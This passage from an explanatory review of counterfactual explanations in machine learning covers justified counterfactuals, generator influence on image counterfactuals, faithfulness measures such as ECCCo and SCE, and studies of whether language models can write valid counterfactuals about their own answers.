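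A better check is to compare the results from several starting points, which the method of Wachter and colleagues already produces. If the resulting counterfactuals lie at different distances from the original input, the more distant ones are failures of the search. If they are equally far away, the model has several nearest counterfactuals.

### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

A model classifies every possible input, including those unlike anything in its training data. It may therefore approve small pockets of inputs that contain no approved training example and are surrounded by inputs it refuses. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* that a counterfactual from such a pocket is an artefact and should not serve as an explanation.

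They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the same class, and the predicted class never changes along the path. A computer can't check every point on a path, so they use a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

To measure the risk around an input x, the procedure finds the nearest correctly classified training example from another class and draws a ball around x that just reaches it. It fills the ball with random points, keeps those that the model assigns to the same class as the example, and links any two that are less than ε apart. Groups linked to the example are justified. The procedure then extends the search outwards for the remaining groups, one training example at a time, until each group either connects to an example or stops growing. The groups that stop growing are unjustified.

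They applied this to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and to one support vector machine, an older type of classifier. They used two simple datasets, iris measurements and points in two interlocking crescents, along with Boston house prices and criminal records used to predict reoffending. They then tested three counterfactual methods on the inputs at greatest risk, where at least a quarter of the possible nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

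| Data and model | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified results for the inputs at greatest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Irises, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Crescents, random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| House prices, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| House prices, support vector machine | 29% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

Unjustified counterfactuals were common, but the three methods usually avoided them on the more realistic data. On the reoffending data, at most 6 per cent of the results were unjustified, even for the inputs at greatest risk. Logistic regression has no such pockets, because its boundary is a single flat surface. None of the models was a neural network, so the percentages can't be applied to one.

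Laugel and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose diagnostic tool explains a prediction by comparing the patient with one unlike any in the existing medical cases. The doctor would learn nothing about medicine from this and might be misled. This is a reasonable complaint about faithfulness to the data, not to the model. If a model would approve an applicant whose income was £50 lower, because of a stray pocket in its decision boundary, then a counterfactual that reveals the pocket is true of the model. A developer would want to see it, and a method that hid it by showing a more sensible-looking change would make the model appear better than it is.

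Requiring justification also does little to rule out invisible noise. Laugel and colleagues mention that their ongoing experiments suggested adversarial examples satisfy the definition of justification. So an altered photograph could be connected to real photographs of the new class by an unbroken path and still look exactly like the original.

### What no explainer can guarantee

Each of these problems has a partial remedy, but a single method may not be able to combine them all. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define nine properties that a method might have and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. Every combination that the proofs don't rule out is possible for some method.

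Their running example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a hot day, the heat is what Amgoud and Cooper call a necessary reason for choosing the beach, because any other temperature would lead to a different outing. This is close to what people usually mean by the reason for a decision. But suppose the day is freezing, a friend likes reading, and the classifier chooses the cinema. It would still choose the cinema if the friend liked climbing, if the day were mild, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. This decision has no necessary reason, because every part of the input can be changed in some way that leaves the choice the same.

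This case illustrates one of the impossible combinations. No method can always return an explanation, build it only from facts about the actual input, and guarantee that the decision would change whenever all of those facts were different. Nor can any method always find a set of new values that would guarantee a different decision whatever the other features were. For example, suppose a model approves only applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, and so refuses someone who meets neither. Meeting the first condition would get that person approved only if the second remained unmet, and meeting both would lead to another refusal.

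Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type, which only has to flip the output for the given input. Counterfactuals of this type always exist. When the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, "skiing" is a valid counterfactual, because replacing "reading" with "skiing" changes the outing to the mountain. But on a mild day, a friend who likes skiing still goes to the cinema.

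The theorems apply to methods that must work for every classifier and every input, so a particular decision may well still have a necessary reason. Finding that reason can be computationally hard, even for models that are simple logical formulas with yes-or-no features. A method that looks only for necessary reasons must sometimes return nothing, as it would for the friend who likes reading on a freezing day.

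## Does a realistic counterfactual show the classifier or the generator?

The smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction for a photograph is often invisible, so researchers usually add a second model, a generator trained to produce realistic images. The resulting changes are visible, but they depend on both models, and a viewer can't easily tell which one is responsible for a given change.

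### How the generator takes part

One kind of generator, the variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. REVISE, a method from 2019, searches for a latent code z instead of changing the pixels directly. If G(z) is the image that the VAE builds from z, the search minimises

loss(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z))

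where the loss is a penalty for missing the target class y′. Every candidate is an image that the VAE can draw, which rules out most noise. Other methods use a GAN, a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network whose job is to tell its images from real ones.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step. To make a counterfactual, the software partly covers the original photograph in noise and then removes it, while the classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the target class. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, give the average result of each step as

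(average from the diffusion model) + s · Σ · ∇ log p(target class | noisy image)

where Σ describes the random variation in the step and s sets the strength of the push.

DVCE, one of the methods they studied, involves a third network. Because an ordinary classifier's gradients are noisy, DVCE uses the gradients of a robust classifier, one trained to resist adversarial attacks, and adjusts them to lie within 30 degrees of the original classifier's. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that the robust classifier may obscure what the original classifier contributed. Even with the 30-degree limit, the visible part of the change may come mainly from the robust classifier if most of the original classifier's gradient is noise that the diffusion model then removes.

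Väth and colleagues also generated counterfactuals for a network with random weights. None reached the target class, compared with 45 to 99 per cent for six trained classifiers. This doesn't necessarily show that the counterfactuals reflect what a classifier has learned, because a random network may give nearly every picture the same class, in which case no generator could change the prediction.

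### A smile that adds eight years

Suppose a classifier decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. It uses the smile and, because of a flaw in its training data, a copyright tag in the corner, but it ignores age. Its slopes for smile, apparent age and tag are g = (1, 0, 2).

The generator has two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 raises the smile by 1 and lowers the apparent age by eight years, because the smiling people in the generator's training photographs tended to be younger. Raising z₂ changes only the apparent age. Neither number affects the tag, because the generator never learned to draw tags.

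If J is the table of how much each feature changes with each latent number, a small downhill step in the latent code changes the image by approximately

−γ · J Jᵀ g

where γ is the size of the step. Without the generator, the change would be −γ · g. With γ = 1, the two steps are:

| | Smile | Apparent age | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step without the generator | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Step through the generator | −1 | +8 years | 0 |

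Once the smile has faded enough, the counterfactual is valid and realistic. It shows an older, serious person with the tag still in the corner. A viewer would probably conclude that the classifier associates age with not smiling and does not use the tag, but both conclusions would be wrong.

A penalty for distance would help with age, since the search could use z₂ to make the face younger again. This generator can't remove the tag, so the penalty wouldn't help there. If the generator had no separate control for age, the penalty couldn't fix the change in age either.

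Real generators have the same tendency. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes how changing one attribute of a face often unintentionally changes others that are correlated with it in the data. It gives the generator a causal model of the attributes, so that a change carries over only to those it affects. The resulting images better show what would happen to a person, but they may still include effects that the classifier ignores. *Clarity* (2022), which presents its own counterfactual method, acknowledges that a badly trained generator can introduce biases, and that a malicious user could deliberately train one that way.

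Restricting where the generator can edit the image is a partial remedy. Luu and colleagues use a saliency map of the original class to choose the region to edit, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. This prevents needless changes to the background, but if the map misses a feature that the classifier uses, such as the tag, the counterfactual can't show it.

### Valid without the classifier's help

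A good generator can often produce images that the classifier assigns to the target class, even without being trained to do so. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn an image of one class into an image of another in a series of small steps. Training rewards the network both for matching real images of the target class and for getting the classifier to predict that class. On CIFAR-10, all of its counterfactuals were valid, meaning that the classifier assigned them to the target class. Without the second reward, 68.9 per cent were still valid.

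The classifier still had some influence, because its labels determined the class of each training image. But it was 94.8 per cent accurate, so those labels were nearly the same as the true ones. A valid counterfactual from such a generator may therefore show little more than that the generator can produce images of trucks and the classifier can recognise them.

Sevellec and colleagues also tracked the classifier's prediction as the images changed. In most of their examples, the prediction flipped early, and the remaining steps made the image more plausible. Someone who compares only the first and last images will therefore see many changes that were not needed to flip the prediction. The image at which the prediction flips is better evidence of what the classifier responds to than the final image, though it may look less natural.

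*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates counterfactuals without a classifier. It trains a generator on two sets of medical images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and separates what the sets have in common from what is specific to each. Swapping the specific part turns a healthy scan into one with a tumour, or the reverse. A classifier not used to generate the images assigned the intended label to 91.4 per cent of the altered brain scans and 98.1 per cent of the altered blood cell images.

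He and Gori want to avoid the biases of classifiers, which is a good reason to use this method for studying how diseased and healthy tissue differ. But they also call the results explanations of classifiers, and leaving out a classifier's biases is a serious fault in an explanation of it. The pictures would be identical for every classifier, including one that relies on a hospital's tag, so they would not show that bias to a developer looking for it.

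### A nine that becomes a seven

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) tried to define what makes one valid counterfactual more faithful than another. They trained a simple network to classify MNIST digits with over 90 per cent accuracy, then used three methods to turn a correctly classified picture of a 9 into a 7.

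Wachter and colleagues' method returned a picture almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs the classifier is confident about, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE returned a picture that looked much more like a 7. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a 7.

Altmeyer and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement between an explanation and the model's predictions. Every valid counterfactual has full fidelity, because the prediction shown with it is the model's own. Fidelity therefore can't be used to choose between the three pictures. Plausibility would favour REVISE's picture, but that picture is realistic partly because of the VAE.

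They solve this by comparing the counterfactual with two distributions. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real data of the target class, p(x | 7). It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier learned for that class, p_θ(x | 7), where θ stands for the classifier's weights. They describe faithfulness as consistency with "what the model has learned about the data".

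An ordinary classifier doesn't produce images, so they borrow a technique from energy-based models. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. They define the energy E of an image for the class 7 as minus the logit for 7, and treat images with low energy as likely. To draw a sample, they start from a random image and repeatedly apply

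new x = x − (ε² / 2) · ∇E(x) + ε · r

where ε is a small step size and r is random noise. The image drifts towards whatever the classifier scores highly as a 7, while the noise keeps the samples varied. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from many such samples. Its implausibility is its average distance from real training examples of the target class.

Their own method, ECCCo, needs no generator. It minimises

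classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · E(x′) + λ₃ · size of the prediction set

The energy term draws the counterfactual x′ towards inputs that are typical of the target class according to the classifier. The last term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to turn the classifier's output for an input into a set of plausible labels. A large set means that the classifier is uncertain, so the search avoids such inputs.

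Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets, including credit records, California house prices and pictures of digits and clothes. The table shows the results for house prices; lower scores are better. The first classifier is an ensemble of ordinary networks, and the second is an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to produce realistic inputs as well as to classify them. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that first reduces the data to its main directions of variation.

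| Method | Ordinary: unfaithful | Ordinary: implausible | Joint energy: unfaithful | Joint energy: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary classifier, the most faithful counterfactuals are also the least plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues want this, because a method that always gives sensible-looking results would hide that the classifier has learned something strange. For the joint energy models, ECCCo's counterfactuals are far more plausible, and REVISE's are as faithful as ECCCo's. So by this measure a generator barely reduces faithfulness when the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the data.

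For the ordinary classifier, the best and worst generators differ in faithfulness by only about 9 per cent. The differences are smaller for the simple digit network, where ECCCo scored 0.243 and the other generators scored between 0.246 and 0.248. ECCCo also has an advantage in this test because it minimises the same energy that determines the samples. The energy term seems to account for nearly all of ECCCo's gain in faithfulness. For the ordinary ensemble, removing the conformal term changed the unfaithfulness only from 3.69 to 3.70, while removing the energy term raised it to 4.03.

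### Does a classifier know what a seven looks like?

The definition assumes that a classifier has learned a distribution of inputs for each class. Joint energy models are trained to learn this distribution, but an ordinary classifier learns only to tell the classes apart. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit for an image changes the energy but not the probabilities.

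Suppose two networks classify images as 7 or 9. They are identical, except that network 2 subtracts 4 from both logits for image A.

| | Logits for 7 and 9 | Probability of 7 | Energy for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, image A | 5, 1 | 98.2% | −5 |
| Network 1, image B | 3, −3 | 99.8% | −3 |
| Network 2, image A | 1, −3 | 98.2% | −1 |
| Network 2, image B | 3, −3 | 99.8% | −3 |

The two networks give the same value for every class probability, but under network 1, image A is about seven times as likely as B to be a sample of a 7, while under network 2, B is about seven times as likely as A. The more faithful counterfactual for one network would therefore be the less faithful one for the other. Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either network, because it evaluates only their class probabilities. A trained network's logits aren't completely arbitrary, since its design and training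 method also shape them, but the network isn't trained to make them describe what a 7 looks like.

The measure also doesn't depend on the original image. If one picture typical of the classifier's 7s were used as the counterfactual for every 9 in the dataset, it would get the same good score each time, however many irrelevant strokes it changed. That picture would show what the classifier labels as a 7, which is useful to a developer, but not why the classifier labeled a particular image as a 9.

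ECCCo still provides good evidence that realism can come from the generator alone, and its comparison between the two kinds of classifier makes sense even if one rejects its definition of faithfulness. Its faithfulness measure is best suited to classifiers trained to model their inputs. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also needs the model's gradients, which rules out decision trees, and that its results depend on the choice of distance.

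### Looking for a flaw that is there

Tests in which the classifier's reasons are already known don't need such a definition. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has focused too much on image quality and small changes. They would rather have an ugly counterfactual that correctly shows what a classifier uses than a beautiful one that doesn't. They take three requirements from a 1993 paper on expert systems: an explanation should be true to the model, understandable, and sufficient to act on.

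The SCE method keeps the diffusion model but adds several safeguards. It trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, so the search is less likely to stop at a small local quirk. At every step, it restores the parts of the picture that didn't need to change. After finding one counterfactual, it blocks that change and searches for a different one. It still uses the original classifier to check whether the prediction has flipped.

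Bender and colleagues compared SCE with three other diffusion methods on networks with planted flaws. In one dataset, a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. In another, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to use the background. In a third, all the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of valid counterfactuals that also flipped a separately trained copy of the network. The second is the percentage of the network's errors that disappeared after a simulated expert used the counterfactuals to correct the training data.

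| Method | Smiles with a tag | Squares | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56 / 38 | 100 / 0 | 29 / 7 |
| DiME | 12 / 3 | 28 / 9 | 45 / −4 |
| FastDiME | 15 / 8 | 37 / −3 | 60 / 16 |
| SCE | 100 / 70 | 96 / 93 | 100 / 22 |

The first number favours SCE because SCE finds its counterfactuals on a copy of the network. ACE's perfect score on the squares means little, because ACE flipped only 3.4 per cent of the images. The second number is better evidence, since it measures whether the counterfactuals exposed the flaw well enough for someone to fix it. On the squares, Bender and colleagues also measured how often the counterfactuals changed the background, compared with how often they should have. DiME scored zero, so even its valid counterfactuals never revealed the feature the network relied on.

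Without the diffusion model, the share of errors that SCE removed on the squares fell from 93 to 33 per cent. So a generator can make it easier to find a classifier's real flaw, a benefit to weigh against the risk of invented changes.

In one example, SCE changed a classifier's prediction from "blond" to "not blond" in two ways, by darkening the hair or by altering features associated with men and women. A generator could easily make the second kind of change because of its own learned tendencies. But if the hair stays blond while the prediction flips, the classifier must be responding to something else in the picture. Restoring the unchanged parts of the picture therefore matters for faithfulness.

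The expert in these tests is a program that knows the right answers, so the figures are probably higher than a person would achieve. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares the same kind of repair with four alternatives, using little training data and very strong spurious correlations. The counterfactual method improved the networks most consistently. The study shares an author with the earlier work, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Bender and colleagues describe the search as a delicate combination of mechanisms and helper models.

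### A reflection in the classifier's features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to take the decisive step inside the classifier. The last layer of an image network separates classes by a flat boundary in a space of features z. If w · z + b is the difference between the scores of the target class and the original class, the method moves the features straight towards the boundary and through it:

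z_k = z − 2k · ( (w · z + b) / ‖w‖² ) · w

At k = 0.5 the features are on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are at the mirror image of the starting point, where the probabilities of the two classes are swapped. The user can watch the picture change as k increases.

This part of the method depends only on the classifier, but a trained decoder still has to turn the features into a picture. Many pictures can have the same features, and the decoder determines which one is produced. On larger images, the features alone gave blurry or artificial results, so Chowdhury and colleagues let fine detail from the original image bypass them, and used class activation maps, a relative of Grad-CAM, to limit where the picture changes. The generator still has a role, though a smaller one than in REVISE.

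On MNIST, 99 per cent of the counterfactuals just past the boundary remained valid after blurring, a check for adversarial noise, compared with 79 per cent for the best GAN-based method. The figure was also 99 per cent for clothes and blood cells, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of those counterfactuals as adversarial, so surviving a blur is evidently not enough to make a change meaningful. They also measured how closely the classifier's features for each finished image matched the intended features, but only for their own method, so its faithfulness cannot be compared with that of other methods.

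### Changing the classifier instead

A generator is needed to make counterfactuals realistic only when the classifier's own counterfactuals are not. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) showed that a direct search over pixels can produce meaningful counterfactuals for classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, while the same search failed for a plain classifier.

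Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, build this aim into the training itself. At each round, the software generates counterfactuals for some of the training examples and adjusts the network to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ · ( E(real example) − E(counterfactual) ) + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · penalty on large energies

The second term lowers the energy of real examples of the target class and raises that of the counterfactuals, until the two are hard to tell apart. The adversarial loss trains the network to keep the original label for counterfactuals from early in the search, which have barely changed. This training also addresses part of the objection to ECCCo, because the logits now have to reflect which inputs are realistic.

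The researchers compared the results with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. Implausibility fell by 59 per cent on an artificial dataset of concentric circles, by 10 to 11 per cent on three datasets of house prices and credit records, and by 6 per cent on MNIST. It did not change significantly on census data or on one of the artificial datasets. The reduction of "up to 90%" in the paper's introduction comes from a different measure, again on the circles.

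Training with REVISE instead usually produced smaller improvements and was more likely to make plausibility worse. This would be expected if REVISE's realism comes largely from its VAE, because its counterfactuals would then contain less information about the network's faults.

Users can also mark some features, such as age, as unchangeable, and the training then makes the network rely less on them. On average, this reduced the change needed for a different decision by about 18 per cent, but the change grew by 18 per cent on one credit dataset and by 35 per cent on MNIST. The search also failed more often on some data, and on the census records the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 99 to 68 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary test data was mostly unaffected, though it dropped substantially on one of the credit datasets.

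The comparison was with a network trained in the standard way, and all the networks were small, so it is unclear how well the method would work for large image classifiers. The method also produces a new classifier rather than explaining the original one. A lender that retrained its model this way could explain later decisions better, but those explanations wouldn't apply to refusals the old model had already issued.

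## Are these explanations faithful for language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a saliency map for text scores each token. The model also writes one token at a time, and each new token is a separate prediction with its own map. Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most attribution methods are poorly suited to generating text this way, because researchers designed them for models like BERT that read a whole text at once.

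Words are also harder to remove or adjust than pixels. Deleting one word can turn "not bad" into "bad" or leave something that isn't a sentence, and a gradient search can't move a small step from "dull" towards "engaging". However, a user can ask a language model how the input would have to change for its answer to be different. The search methods described earlier run the model on each candidate, but this reply, called a self-generated counterfactual, may be false because it isn't checked unless someone runs the model on the changed input.

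### Scoring a model's own counterfactual

A valid counterfactual is also minimal if it changes no more than necessary. Minimality is hard to measure for ordinary text, because nobody can try every possible sentence to find the smallest change that works. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables of inputs, which they turned into short descriptions. They asked each model about every row of the table, so they knew where its answers changed. They measured distance as the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range:

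d(z, z′) = (1/p) · Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

where p is the number of features. A simplified version of their house price task shows how the scoring works. Suppose that houses differ only in bedrooms and bathrooms, and that a model answers the question "Is the price above $1.5 million?" as follows:

| | 1 bedroom | 2 bedrooms | 3 bedrooms | 4 bedrooms | 5 bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom | no | no | no | no | yes |
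| 2 bathrooms | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 bathrooms | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The original house has three bedrooms and one bathroom. The nearest house that gets a "yes" has five bedrooms and one bathroom, at a distance of (2/4 + 0/2) / 2 = 0.25. The excess distance of a valid proposal is its distance minus 0.25.

| Model's proposal | Distance | Valid | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
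| 4 bedrooms, 1 bathroom | 0.125 | no | not counted |
| 5 bedrooms, 1 bathroom | 0.25 | yes | 0 |
| 4 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms | 0.375 | yes | 0.125 |
| 5 bedrooms, 3 bathrooms | 0.75 | yes | 0.5 |

The last proposal is valid, but it would be equally valid for every other house that got a "no", so a user learns almost nothing about this house from it.

### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models used a person's age and education to predict whether their income was above $50,000; a house's area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million; and a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they had heart disease. Each dataset had between 1,600 and 1,936 rows.

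After each prediction, a plain prompt asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. A second prompt, used separately, asked for the smallest revision that would do this and explained the distance formula. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Valid, plain prompt | Valid, minimal prompt | Excess distance, plain prompt | Excess distance, minimal prompt |
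|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

With the plain prompt, the models' proposed changes nearly always flipped their own answers, but were usually much larger than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house in the table in 46 per cent of cases. With the minimal prompt, most proposed changes were too small to flip the answer. The low excess distances in the last column overstate how well the models did, because they leave out these failures and a small change is most likely to succeed when the original input was already close to a flip.

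The models found a nearest counterfactual in 3 per cent of cases with the plain prompt and 15 per cent with the minimal one. No model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

Mayne and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the failure. Unstable predictions explain little of it, since 91 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals on the income question were invalid under all 50 rewordings. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole reason either. Given a house and four others, o3 always identified the one closest to the first, and the two DeepSeek models did so at least 98 per cent of the time, although the remaining models did so only 58 to 72 per cent of the time.

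The most likely reason is that the models didn't try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model compared distances correctly but often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect. Prompting it to imagine its own answer to at least five candidates raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one model and a written trace may not match the computation behind it.

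The tables are artificial, with two to four features. Mayne and colleagues expect worse results on realistic data but don't test this. For tables this small, though, we don't need to rely on the model's own explanation, because a program can run the model on every row and find the nearest one where the prediction changes.

### A care package that should weigh 25 pounds

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) used a wider range of tasks but didn't measure the distance to the nearest input that flips the prediction. It tested seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were making yes-or-no decisions about people, predicting income, classifying the sentiment of financial tweets and film reviews, solving school mathematics problems, and judging whether one sentence follows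 from another.

In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a care package weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the initial weight of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22; changing it to 3.5 would have made it 25. When the researchers gave the model the revised problem as a new question, it answered 26.

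The researchers tested each counterfactual both in a new conversation and in the original one, where the model could still see its first answer and the request to change it. The table shows how often the answer matched the target. The range leaves out Gemma 2 9B, which rarely produced a counterfactual at all on three of the tasks.

| Task | Six models, new conversation | Llama 3.3 70B, new conversation | Llama 3.3 70B, original conversation |
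|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | 33–90% | 90% | 77% |
| Income | 6–100% | 67% | 99% |
| Financial tweets | 65–88% | 88% | 71% |
| Film reviews | 42–99% | 94% | 86% |
| Mathematics | 0–13% | 13% | 61% |
| Sentence pairs | 23–87% | 87% | 69% |

The last two columns show that the test result can depend on which conversation is used. In mathematics, the original conversation contains the target number, and the model may simply repeat it. The new conversation is the fairer test because it shows what the model does with the revised input alone.

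Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking the model for the words behind its first answer, then letting it change only those words. This did not consistently help. For Llama 3.3 70B, validity on decisions about people fell from 90 to 47 per cent.

The mathematics results are the most striking but the hardest to interpret. The models had to give the final number without showing working, so a failure may reflect poor arithmetic rather than poor self-knowledge. In the care package example, the model revised the problem incorrectly and also got the answer to the revised problem wrong. Success on the film reviews may not demonstrate self-knowledge, because almost any reviewer could turn a negative sentence into a positive one. In their valid attempts, the models changed an average of between 42 and 80 per cent of the text.

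### Larger models and harder questions

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models were much better at writing counterfactuals that flipped their own answers. They tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and sentence pairs. On reviews, the smallest Llama succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the largest 89 per cent. On average, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. In the results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model of a family also did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, although their text describes the opposite pattern.

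The bigger models also made a larger share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence. Asking a model to name the important words first usually increased this share and kept the text closer to the original, which made the explanations more plausible. It did not make them noticeably more faithful, because the answer flipped an average of 63 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the plain prompt and 65 per cent when the model could see its first answer while writing the counterfactual.

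Kalyvas and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the flip rate, which other researchers call validity. Their models had only two possible answers, and closeness to the original text doesn't show whether a smaller change would have worked. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, who found high validity but poor minimality in large models, with no clear advantage for the more capable ones.

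Medical questions are harder because they have several possible answers. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for the smallest plausible change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25 per cent, succeeded.

In a successful attempt, MedGemma 27B doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. In a failed one, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, but still gave the same answer. In 57 per cent of the failures, the edit did not change the answer. Another 26 per cent changed too much of the case, and 16 per cent restated the target answer instead of changing the facts.

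Models that answered questions accurately did not always produce valid counterfactuals. A DeepSeek-R1 model answered 82 per cent of the original questions correctly but produced a valid counterfactual only 10 per cent of the time. MedGemma did best on both measures, with 87 per cent of answers correct and 63 per cent of counterfactuals valid.

These rates are not comparable with those of the 2025 studies. An attempt counted only if it reached the specified answer and other language models judged the change plausible and limited. GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models tested, made most of these judgements, and no clinician checked them. The specified answer was the first other option on the list, so in some cases it may have been impossible to reach with a small change.

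The clinical study included newer models, such as GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. But neither 2026 study measured the distance to the nearest flip, and neither included the leading proprietary models of that year. It is therefore unclear whether such models still have the problem that Mayne and colleagues found in o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Letting someone else write the change

A researcher can avoid relying on a model's self-knowledge by editing the input and running the model on the edited version. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to each medical case, and the answer changed in 20 per cent of 5,400 comparisons. This is weak evidence of bias, because the added sentence also gave the patient's age, usually as 45, which sometimes contradicted the case. The models also ran with some randomness, so some answers would probably have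 changed anyway.

For larger edits, a second language model can do the writing. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, asked one to change a single concept in a text, such as the ambiance described in a restaurant review, while keeping related concepts fixed. The estimated effect of the concept is then the difference between two predictions:

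effect = f(rewritten review) − f(original review)

An explanation is order-faithful if, whenever it ranks one concept above another, the first has the larger causal effect on the model's predictions. Explanations from approximate counterfactuals provably meet this requirement. No method that uses only the observed data can guarantee this, because a hidden common cause can reverse the true order without changing the explanation. In tests on restaurant reviews, rewriting the reviews to create counterfactuals estimated effects very well for five models, including two with billions of parameters.

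The guarantee depends on the rewritten texts getting the same predictions, on average, as true counterfactuals would. If the second model also makes a review angrier when asked only to make the food worse, the measured effect of the food will include the effect of the anger. The same problem arises with image generators that make a face look older when they remove its smile. Text has the advantage that people can read both versions and see what else changed.

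### Which words mattered?

Tests of token attribution have to remove words somehow, and the damage can distort the result as it does with photographs. One alternative is soft removal, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the numbers that represent the other words with zeros. The test then measures how far the model's prediction shifts:

sufficiency = 1 − (shift when high-scoring words tend to stay) / (shift when every word is blank), or 0 if this is negative

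comprehensiveness = (shift when high-scoring words tend to go) / (shift when every word is blank)

A good method should score high on both. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a method can get a better sufficiency score by giving high scores to everything, because it then keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.089 and five other established methods.

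Their correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

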